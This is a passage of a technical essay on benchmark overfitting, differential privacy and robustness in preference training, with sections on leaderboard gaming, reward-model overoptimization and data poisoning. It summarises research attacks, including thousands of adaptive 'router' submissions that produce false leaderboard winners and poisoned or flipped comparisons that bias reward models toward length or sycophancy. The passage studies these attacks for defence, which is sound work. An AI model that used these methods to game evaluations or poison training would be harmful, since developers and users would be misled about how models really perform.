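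Blum and Hardt had offered an explanation. If researchers check the test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best, they behave as though the Ladder were in place. That would also explain why nobody needed privacy noise, but it assumes a single score and a single "best".

### What changes with many criteria

Language-model benchmarks usually report several scores, such as those for mathematics, coding and safety, and users weigh them differently. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks. A second model with 40% on both is better for someone who weighs the tasks equally, and a third with 90% and 10% is best for someone who cares only about the second task. Each model sets a record for some users, so a leaderboard that reports all these records reveals information about the hidden test each time.

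Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test must be to keep all such comparisons within a fixed error in the worst case, when a developer makes k submissions, each based on the earlier results. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows like log k. Once there are about log k criteria, it grows like √k, as it does when the operator has to answer arbitrary questions about the data. The theorem leaves out constants, so it doesn't give actual test sizes, but going from one million submissions to four million would double the required size under √k growth and hardly change it under log k growth. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard shows no scores and only identifies an approximately best model for each weighting.

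Limiting how users can compare models can help a lot. If users can rank models by individual criteria but not by combinations of them, the √k requirement applies only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Their own method, Frontier Ladder, combines the Ladder's selective release with differential privacy. It keeps a set of score profiles, each listing one model's errors on all the criteria, and handles a new submission in these steps:

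1. Find the weighting under which the new profile improves most on the profiles already kept.
2. Compare that improvement with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison.
3. If the improvement is too small, keep nothing.
4. If it is large enough, add Gaussian noise to the profile and keep it.
5. Answer users' questions from the kept profiles only.

As in Thresholdout, the privacy loss depends mainly on how often a submission passes the threshold. A version without noise would also work, but with noise the required test size grows only with the square root of the number of updates. With many criteria, there are too many updates for this to help. A simpler private method that adds noise to every best score achieves the √k rate.

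Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem could arise on real benchmarks by attacking saved results from four of them. Their attacker picked two existing language models and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. The attacker submitted the routers, kept those that looked promising based on the leaderboard's feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. This takes almost no computation, because the two models' answers are already on file.

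The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it showed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final router beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking.

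| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 95% | 49% |

No final router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. With scalar feedback, showing only new records still produced a false winner about half the time on average. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a percentage point cut the false-winner rate to 8% with scalar feedback and 67% with Pareto feedback. A larger margin also hides more real improvements.

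These are deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. The reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle don't resolve this, because they covered benchmarks with one main score.

### Picking the best of several private variants

Developers can overfit to human-preference leaderboards even though these don't use a fixed test. Chatbot Arena turns its votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Singh and colleagues found that the site let some developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site.

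"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of how much luck affects scores, in which the same model was submitted twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. If those ranges are 95% intervals, the best score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high on average. The paper also simulates variants that differ in quality, but it reports the gain from picking the best one inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

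In a second test, two different versions of one model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real. Choosing a variant that voters truly prefer isn't overfitting to chance, and a differentially private release of the scores would not and should not prevent it.

The site could remove the part of the chosen variant's score that is due to luck by rating it only on votes cast after the developer chose it, which is simpler than adding noise. New votes arrive every day, and they played no part in the selection. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all tested variants and capping their number, for instance at three at a time.

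Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stops being credible. The answer depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Picking the best variant gains nothing if they all make the same mistakes, because their scores rise and fall together. If their errors are independent, each variant adds another chance of a high score by luck. Under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related variants require the same correction as five to 19 independent ones.

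That similarity is hard to measure because the result depends on how the questions are combined and sampled. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on mathematics and general knowledge. With all questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. Their average scores on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.46, because the mathematics test had fewer questions and therefore contributed 91% of the random variation in the average. When they treated whole subjects in the knowledge test as the unit of sampling, the correlation rose to 0.92.

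They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even without correcting for hidden variants, so the correction could change the result for very few pairs. One exception is the first-place model. After correcting for 27 hidden variants, its lead remains significant only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other uncertainties, and nobody outside the company can check those correlations.

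The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any results. It does not cover a developer who uses the scores from one batch to design the next, which is the case Thresholdout and the Ladder address. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many variants they tested and provide a record of when they fixed the list, or confirm the winner on independent data.

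### Learning what the voters like

The largest gain that Singh and colleagues report came from training on the leaderboard's own data. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% overall. The improvement didn't carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then to 65.9%.

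Some of the gain may come from repeated or reworded prompts, and differentially private training could reduce that part. The rest presumably comes from learning which topics, formats and styles the site's users prefer. Thousands of examples reflect these preferences, so limiting the influence of each example doesn't stop the model from learning them, just as it doesn't stop the model from learning annotators' shared preference for cautious answers. Testing on held-out votes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those voters have the same tastes.

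Whether this counts as overfitting depends on whom the voters represent. If a developer's customers resemble Chatbot Arena's users, the developer has learned what its customers want. But the site attracts many programmers and people who like puzzles. Singh and colleagues mention a released sample of 33,000 conversations that contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A better score on the site may be worth little to a developer whose customers are different.

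Access to this data was also unequal. Models from Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Testing more variants brings in more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Limits on private testing would therefore reduce both lucky scores and the opportunity to learn voters' tastes, which privacy noise can't do.

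### Two votes out of 57,477

A leaderboard's ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. They confirmed every reported change this way, though an even smaller set might exist.

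Removing just two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these affect Bradley–Terry scores the most, and they have the same effect when developers train a reward model.

Differential privacy would hide the influence of such votes, but the definition itself implies a cost. Suppose a private ranking method names the true leader with probability p, with or without the two votes. With them, it names model A with probability p. Without them, model B leads, so the method names A with probability 1 − p at most. Two votes can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of e^(2ε) at most, so

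p ≤ e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε))

The method can be right at most 88% of the time at ε = 1 and at most 55% at ε = 0.1, which is barely better than chance. If m votes decide the lead, mε replaces 2ε in the formula. The table applies the formula to several leaderboards that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested.

| Leaderboard | Votes that decide first place | Total votes | Highest chance of naming the leader at ε = 0.1 |
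|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 55% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 86% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 94% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 99.8% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 99.99% |

Noise that hides single votes scrambles rankings that rest on a few votes, but it need not disturb a clear lead. The scrambling arguably reflects real uncertainty, since a lead of two votes is almost no evidence of which model is better, but it doesn't make the close ranking any more accurate. A site can declare a tie instead, without adding errors. Chatbot Arena already publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals, although Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases in which a sole leader lost its position in that ranking too after a small share of the votes was removed.

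MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards. It covers only six models, and expert annotators judge their answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that it was more robust because of the quality of its questions and judges. Adding privacy noise has the opposite effect from improving the questions and judges, because it makes the true differences between models harder to see.

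### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers also choose reward models by their benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had never been published, and the researchers checked them for overlap with 20 widely used benchmarks. These steps keep leaked questions out of the test, at least until the new prompts become training data themselves.

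Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new test than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may be because the new questions are harder and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half. But there was also slight evidence of overfitting. Scores on the two tests agreed closely for reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained and less closely for other developers' models, as one would expect if those developers had tuned their models to the older test.

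Thresholdout and the Ladder couldn't have prevented such tuning, because they require the operator to hide the test answers. Anyone can download RewardBench and calculate exact scores as often as they like.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether a good score on RewardBench 2 predicts good results in use. They had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from one language model on seven tasks, including mathematics and programming. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for light optimization. Because each choice was among only 16 answers, the experiment provides little evidence about the range in which Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

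The benchmark predicted performance much less well for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so the results would not show any later decline from overoptimization.

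Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting. Yet eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had made two passes, and several reward models with more than one pass also did well in reinforcement learning. The extra training did no visible harm in those cases, so there was less harm from memorization for a cap on each comparison's influence to prevent.

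## Whose influence does the cap remove: attackers, minorities or both?

With δ = 0, k comparisons together can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, this group-privacy factor is 2.7 for 10 comparisons and about 148 for 50. The factor is the same whoever supplied the comparisons and whatever their reasons, so a small factor that limits an attacker's ability to corrupt the reward model also keeps the model from learning much about what the only speakers of a minority language in the dataset want.

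### Poisoned comparisons

Poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used group privacy to bound the damage from an attacker who knows the data and the training procedure, but not the random noise. The attacker tries to minimize a loss that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. Altering k records can't reduce the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, the attacker therefore needs to alter at least 7 records to halve the expected loss and at least 24 to cut it by 90%.

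These minimums don't depend on the size of the dataset, and real attacks seem to behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An attack needed nearly the same number of malicious documents at every size, and the same was true of fine-tuning. So more data alone doesn't make a developer safer. But central privacy reduces accuracy less on a larger dataset, so the developer can use a smaller ε for the same loss of accuracy, which raises the number of records an attacker needs.

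A positive δ weakens the protection. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Ma and colleagues' lower bound on how far the attacker remains from the goal falls to zero once the attacker alters 93 records, even if the attacker starts as far away as possible. In their experiments, attacks on private learners worked once the attacker could alter enough records, but did less damage than the theory allows. Either privacy protects better than the theorem guarantees or stronger attacks exist.

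*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger guarantee for agents that learn from recorded decisions. Its defence uses differentially private training to limit the loss of performance to 50% when up to 7% of the data is poisoned. An earlier method could guarantee this for only 0.008% of the data. The same guarantee would be hard to reach for preference data with the simple formula. Keeping half the performance requires e^(−kε) to be at least 0.5, and 7% of 100,000 comparisons is 7,000, so ε could be at most about 0.0001. Finer accounting of the kind used in that paper would relax this requirement, but nobody has shown by how much for a reward model.

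*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates limits on the damage poisoning can do to a simple reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings. It warns that feedback from ordinary users could let attackers make a reward model favour particular demographic groups or political entities.

### Wrong labels before and after the flips

Careless annotators also supply wrong labels. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses wrong labels and privacy together. Its method is a variant of direct preference optimization with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice, which never exceeds 1, so one wrong label can't produce a very large loss.

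Suppose each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary source instead of the annotator's real preference, and a computer also applies randomized response. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most

c/√n + √α, if the wrong labels enter before the flips

c/√n + √(α × c), if they enter after the flips

where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

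Changing labels after the random flips distorts the estimate more than changing them before. Say people are evenly split between answers A and B, and someone changes 1% of the labels to "A" regardless of the real choice, which raises A's share to 50.5%. If this happens before the flips, the computer flips the false labels as often as the honest ones, and the usual correction recovers 50.5%. If it happens afterwards, the correction at ε = 0.1 multiplies the half-point rise by 20, so the developer estimates that 60% of people prefer A. When the flips take place on annotators' own devices, a dishonest annotator can cause this larger error by skipping the flip.

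These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second order must be worse. Zhou and colleagues expect it is, because researchers have proved such a difference for estimating averages. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) assumes a linear reward model and a stronger attacker, and its error term for the second order is c√α. At ε = 0.1, this term is 20 times √α, compared with 4.5 times in *Square χPO*.

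Under central privacy, the labels are always wrong before the noise is added, and the error term is again √α. (The algorithm for this case is impractical because it has to sample from all the policies under consideration.) A smaller ε doesn't reduce the harm from wrong labels in any of these bounds. This is compatible with the protection against poisoning, because α is a share of the data rather than a fixed number of labels. If 1% of 100,000 labels are wrong, the joint budget for those 1,000 labels at ε = 0.1 is 100, and a factor of e^100 is too large to rule anything out. The cap can stop a few altered comparisons from having much effect, but it can't protect against a steady percentage of careless ones.

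### Why a model may need to fit rare cases

Limiting the influence of rare comparisons has a drawback if they contain information that the rest of the data lacks. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) divides the data into many small subpopulations, each with its own correct label. In preference data, a subpopulation could be one kind of prompt, such as questions about repairing clarinets.

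Some kinds of prompt appear in the training data only once. Such a kind may make up about 1/n of all prompts, where n is the number of training examples. Similar prompts will then come up again, and a model that hasn't fit the example will keep getting them wrong. Or the kind may be so rare that it will hardly ever return, in which case fitting the example does little good or harm. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to fit it either way.

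By the theorem, a learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ times the number of examples it fails to fit among those that are the only ones from their subpopulation. Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example, 50,000 subpopulations follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With n = 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fits these poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

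Even label privacy prevents this kind of fitting. If the other data leave two answers equally likely, a model trained with pure ε-differential privacy predicts the recorded answer with probability at most e^ε/2, or 55% at ε = 0.1. Under group privacy, the limit is looser for subpopulations with several examples.

Label privacy adds more error for smaller groups. Feldman compares a group of 50,000 examples with a group of 10,000. Both have 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels. At ε = 1.8, label privacy adds about 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one.

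It is uncertain how far the argument applies to human preferences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear whether the argument extends to typical datasets, and that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong. This matters for preference data because annotators often disagree. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model combine their features in new ways.

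Optimization creates a further difficulty, because fitting rare comparisons can be right for a model that only predicts choices but dangerous for one used to optimize a policy. Feldman counts errors on fresh examples from the same source, where a mistake about a rare case seldom comes up. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a reward model that fits answer C's one lucky win will rarely be wrong on fresh comparisons, since C hardly ever appears in them, but the optimized policy gives C every time.

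### How DP-SGD affects small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Without differential privacy, the model recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it still recognized 98% of twos but only 77% of eights. With 50 images of eights, it couldn't learn the digit at any ε below 10.

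The privacy definition doesn't require such a loss. For 500 images at ε = 6.23, the joint budget is above 3,000, which would allow a procedure to learn the digit perfectly. The loss comes from the way DP-SGD combines clipping and noise. A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three eights. The model gets them wrong more often, so their gradients are longer and clipping removes more of each one. The noise can then drown out the few shortened gradients. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on eights only to 93%.

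Similar patterns appeared in other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of tweets, where accuracy fell more for African-American English than for Standard American English. Even a large group can lose more accuracy if its data are harder to learn. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that under-represented groups are at a disadvantage in small networks.

Later researchers disputed how general the effect is. A 2023 study suggested that it mostly disappears when developers tune the training settings for DP-SGD instead of reusing those from ordinary training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tables of personal data and on images, mostly at ε = 5. Tuning often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap. The results varied by dataset and measure, and a gap in accuracy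 did not always come with a gap in other measures of performance. Tuning on the private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

### Tests on language models and preferences

Language models trained with DP-SGD also have trouble learning rare information. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked the claims. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model without fine-tuning scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing about these topics from the new articles. In a separate test that varied how often each fact appeared, the privately trained model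 needed several repetitions to learn a fact. Under stricter privacy budgets, it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

There is less evidence for preference data. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, try to preserve differences between people. They sort comparisons into clusters with similar preferences, train a private reward model for each cluster, and use these models to label new responses. Using several clusters gave better results than using one. However, the method discards clusters with too few comparisons, because the privacy accounting needs a minimum cluster size. It would therefore discard all the data from a minority that forms its own small cluster, and the average win rates in the paper wouldn't show this.

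Modelling groups separately may not help small groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that separate modelling generally reduces inequality between groups, but that under strong privacy it disadvantages the minority because the noise is larger relative to the minority's data.

Minority preferences can also disappear without any privacy noise. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, the non-private baseline trains on the median answer to each survey question, which removes dissenting answers before training starts. *MixDPO* (2026) argues that standard preference training treats all preferences as equally strong, so many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones, and a better average can hide worse results for a small group.

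### Fifty comparisons out of 100,000

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes 50 from speakers of a regional dialect, who all prefer answers in that dialect. No one else's comparisons involve prompts in the dialect. A developer wants the reward model to rank the dialect answer first if these speakers prefer it and second if they don't.

No purely differentially private method can be right in both cases with probability above e^(50ε)/(1 + e^(50ε)), by the same argument as for a leaderboard's top place. The table compares this ceiling with two simple methods. One subtracts the votes against dialect from the votes for it and adds Laplace noise, and the other takes a majority vote after randomized response.

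| ε per comparison | Ceiling | Noisy vote count | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 61% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 86% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.97% |

A developer can still detect the minority's preference at ε = 0.1 by counting the group's votes directly and adding noise to the count, but randomized response needs an ε of about 0.5. The noisy count requires the developer to know that the group exists and to ask about it.

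DP-SGD doesn't need that knowledge, but its result is harder to predict. With Abadi and colleagues' settings (10,000 steps on 1% samples, noise of 4C and a total ε of 1.26), a batch of about 1,000 comparisons contains half a dialect comparison on average. If every dialect comparison pushed the parameters in the same direction with the full length C, the pushes would total 5,000C over the training run, compared with about 400C for the noise in that direction, so in principle the model could easily learn the preference. In a real network, the gradients change direction and compete with those from other data, and the failure to learn a digit from 50 images at ε below 10 suggests that the preference could well be lost.

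Protecting each annotator instead of each comparison lowers the ceiling. If five people supplied the 50 comparisons and ε = 0.1 covers everything each person contributed, the joint budget falls from 5 to 0.5 and the ceiling falls from 99.3% to 62%. Jiang and colleagues guarantee privacy for one preference label at a time and leave protection of whole users to future work.

An attacker who supplied the same 50 comparisons would have the same chances as the dialect speakers, because a privacy budget can only separate groups by size. At ε = 0.05, the noisy count would follow 50 unanimous comparisons 86% of the time but 10 only 61% of the time, whether the 10 came from an attacker or from a smaller minority. The labels alone may not distinguish the two either. For a pilot study on image generators, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) created artificial minority preferences by flipping labels at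 random, because real ones are hard to detect. The paper acknowledges that real minority preferences, unlike random flips, are not spread evenly through the data. To keep the dialect speakers' comparisons and exclude an attacker's, a developer would need other information, such as who the annotators are or whether new annotators from the same group agree.

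## Do other methods give the same protection at lower cost?

If a developer trains only the final layer of a reward model, an ordinary penalty on large weights caps each comparison's influence without adding noise. When the whole network is trained, methods without noise don't provide a useful cap. Several of them have still reduced overoptimization in experiments, while experiments on private training have not shown that it does the same.

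### A penalty on large weights

Take a reward model with a frozen body. Each response has a feature vector φ of length at most B, and its score is the product θ·φ, where θ is a vector of trainable weights. The developer minimizes

average logistic loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let θ be the best weights for n comparisons and θ′ the best weights after someone replaces one of them.

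1. Each comparison's gradient has length at most 2B, as Cho and Sun showed. Replacing one comparison therefore changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 4B/n.
2. At θ′ the gradient of the new objective is zero, so the gradient of the old objective there has length at most 4B/n.
3. The penalty makes the old objective curve upward in every direction. Its gradient is zero at θ and grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from θ.
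4. The distance between θ and θ′ is therefore at most 4B/(λn).

The score difference between any two responses changes by at most 2B times this distance, or 8B²/(λn). The logistic loss changes by no more than the score difference does, so the procedure is uniformly stable and the expected generalization gap is also at most 8B²/(λn). Unlike the privacy theorems, this argument doesn't require a bounded loss.

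With B = 1, λ = 0.01 and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, one comparison can move a score difference by at most 0.012 points. The four comparisons in the invented example could have moved the score of answers full of caveats by at most 0.05 points instead of 2. This limit covers every pair of responses, including those that only an optimized policy would write, so it still holds after optimization, as the privacy guarantee does. It also implies some privacy. One comparison can move a single score by at most 0.006 points, so by the formula for sampling from an ideal KL-regularized policy, each response at β = 0.1 has a privacy budget of about 0.12.

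Publishing the weights with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require adding Gaussian noise to them. By the standard formula, that noise could change a score difference by about 0.6 points, or 50 times as much as one comparison can. A developer who only wants a small generalization gap gains nothing from the noise, but it matters for people's privacy and for questions that the developer chooses after seeing the model.

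The penalty shrinks real preferences along with accidental ones. Suppose the true reward is also a product of weights and features, and its weights have length 2. The expected loss on fresh comparisons then exceeds the true reward's loss by at most 0.032, with 0.02 from shrinking and 0.012 from instability. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the predicted probabilities is at most 0.016. The earlier best-of-n calculations started from an error of 0.35 points per response, which required a squared error of at most 0.0027. Even with the best λ, the bound guarantees that only with about 2.2 million comparisons.

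In Zhu and colleagues' example, a strong enough penalty prevents a single comparison from determining which answer the policy prefers. Suppose A beats B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, C wins its only comparison with A, and each answer has its own feature. With a penalty strength of λ = 0.01, A scores 0.46 and C scores 0.06, so the policy correctly prefers A. At λ = 0.0001, A scores −0.25 and C scores 1.49, so the policy prefers C. One comparison can raise an answer's score by at most 1/(λn), where n is the number of comparisons. That limit is about 0.1 at λ = 0.01 and about 10 at λ = 0.0001.

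### Stability of the policy

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) apply uniform stability to the reinforcement-learning stage in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward of every response is known, so their training data consist of prompts. Their generalization gap is the difference between the policy's performance on n training prompts and its performance on new ones. The result therefore covers overfitting to prompts but not to human comparisons.

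Their main assumption is that the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which the features of responses can vary, with a remainder that shrinks like 1/n. Under this assumption, replacing one prompt changes the objective on any prompt by at most on the order of 1/√n, and the gap shrinks at the same rate up to logarithmic factors. Longer training makes the policy more stable in this analysis, although standard results for non-convex problems predict the opposite. The analysis guarantees the 1/√n rate only after about n² steps of gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent, which is a million or a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. Simulations with up to 32 dimensions agreed with the predicted rates. Li and colleagues also warn that a stable algorithm will pass on societal biases in its training data.

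Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, do analyse learning from comparisons. They use a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and let the policy compete against a copy of itself. The policy is also sensitive to risk, which means that bad outcomes count for more than they would in a plain average. If replacing one comparison changes the risk-adjusted preferences by at most ζ, the policy at equilibrium changes by at most the order of

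√(number of possible responses) × ζ/μ

where μ is the KL penalty β minus a correction for risk. The square root makes this bound useless for language models. Even ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens give a factor of about 3 × 10²³. A second bound avoids this factor by measuring the change as a KL divergence, which is at most ζ²/μ². With ζ = 0.001 and μ = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.0001, so the probability of any set of responses changes by less than one percentage point.

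Both bounds assume a value for the preference model's stability, ζ. Horwitz and colleagues note that regularized convex training can achieve a ζ of order 1/n, as in the derivation above, while deep networks typically achieve only 1/√n. For 64,832 comparisons, ignoring constants, 1/√n is about 250 times as large as 1/n. The noise-free cap is therefore much weaker for the fully trained networks that developers usually use.

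The experiments tested performance on difficult prompts and did not measure overfitting to comparisons. An answer counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of a random sample of prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a similar policy without risk sensitivity. Each figure had a reported uncertainty of about 10 percentage points.

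### Finding the harmful comparisons

A cap treats every comparison as a possible threat. A developer can instead estimate which ones do damage and then correct or delete them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this with a set of trusted validation comparisons. The influence of a training comparison is

−(validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training comparison)

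where H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss. The stability bound for a regularized model assumes the lowest possible curvature and the longest possible gradients, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of each comparison separately.

Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the final calculation took about 90 seconds. An earlier approximation took 28.8 hours.

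To test the method, the researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the result. A randomly chosen flipped comparison had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. With other scoring methods, the figure was about 60%.

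These biases came from roughly 600 to 1,000 comparisons, so differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per comparison would do little to suppress them. Influence functions can find such biases because the preferences in the validation set differ from those in the training data. The developer therefore has to suspect a particular bias and collect examples without it. As few as 50 validation comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With validation data from another dataset, the detection rate for length bias fell from 80% to 62%.

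The researchers also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct, so deleting everything the method flags would also remove good data.

Min and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy after correcting labels but did not optimize a policy against the model. The same formula can estimate how each comparison affects any single quantity, such as the score of a response that a policy exploits. To test whether an exploit depends on only a few comparisons, researchers could use these estimates to choose which ones to delete.

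### Several reward models instead of one

In 2023, Coste and colleagues introduced ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They combined the scores of five reward models in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are conservative because a response scores well only if more than one model rates it highly.

With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either conservative rule, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were wrong. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% when all the labels were correct and 75% when a quarter were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single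 reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

Later results with human preference data were less favourable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models. These had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary validation data, but when picking the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

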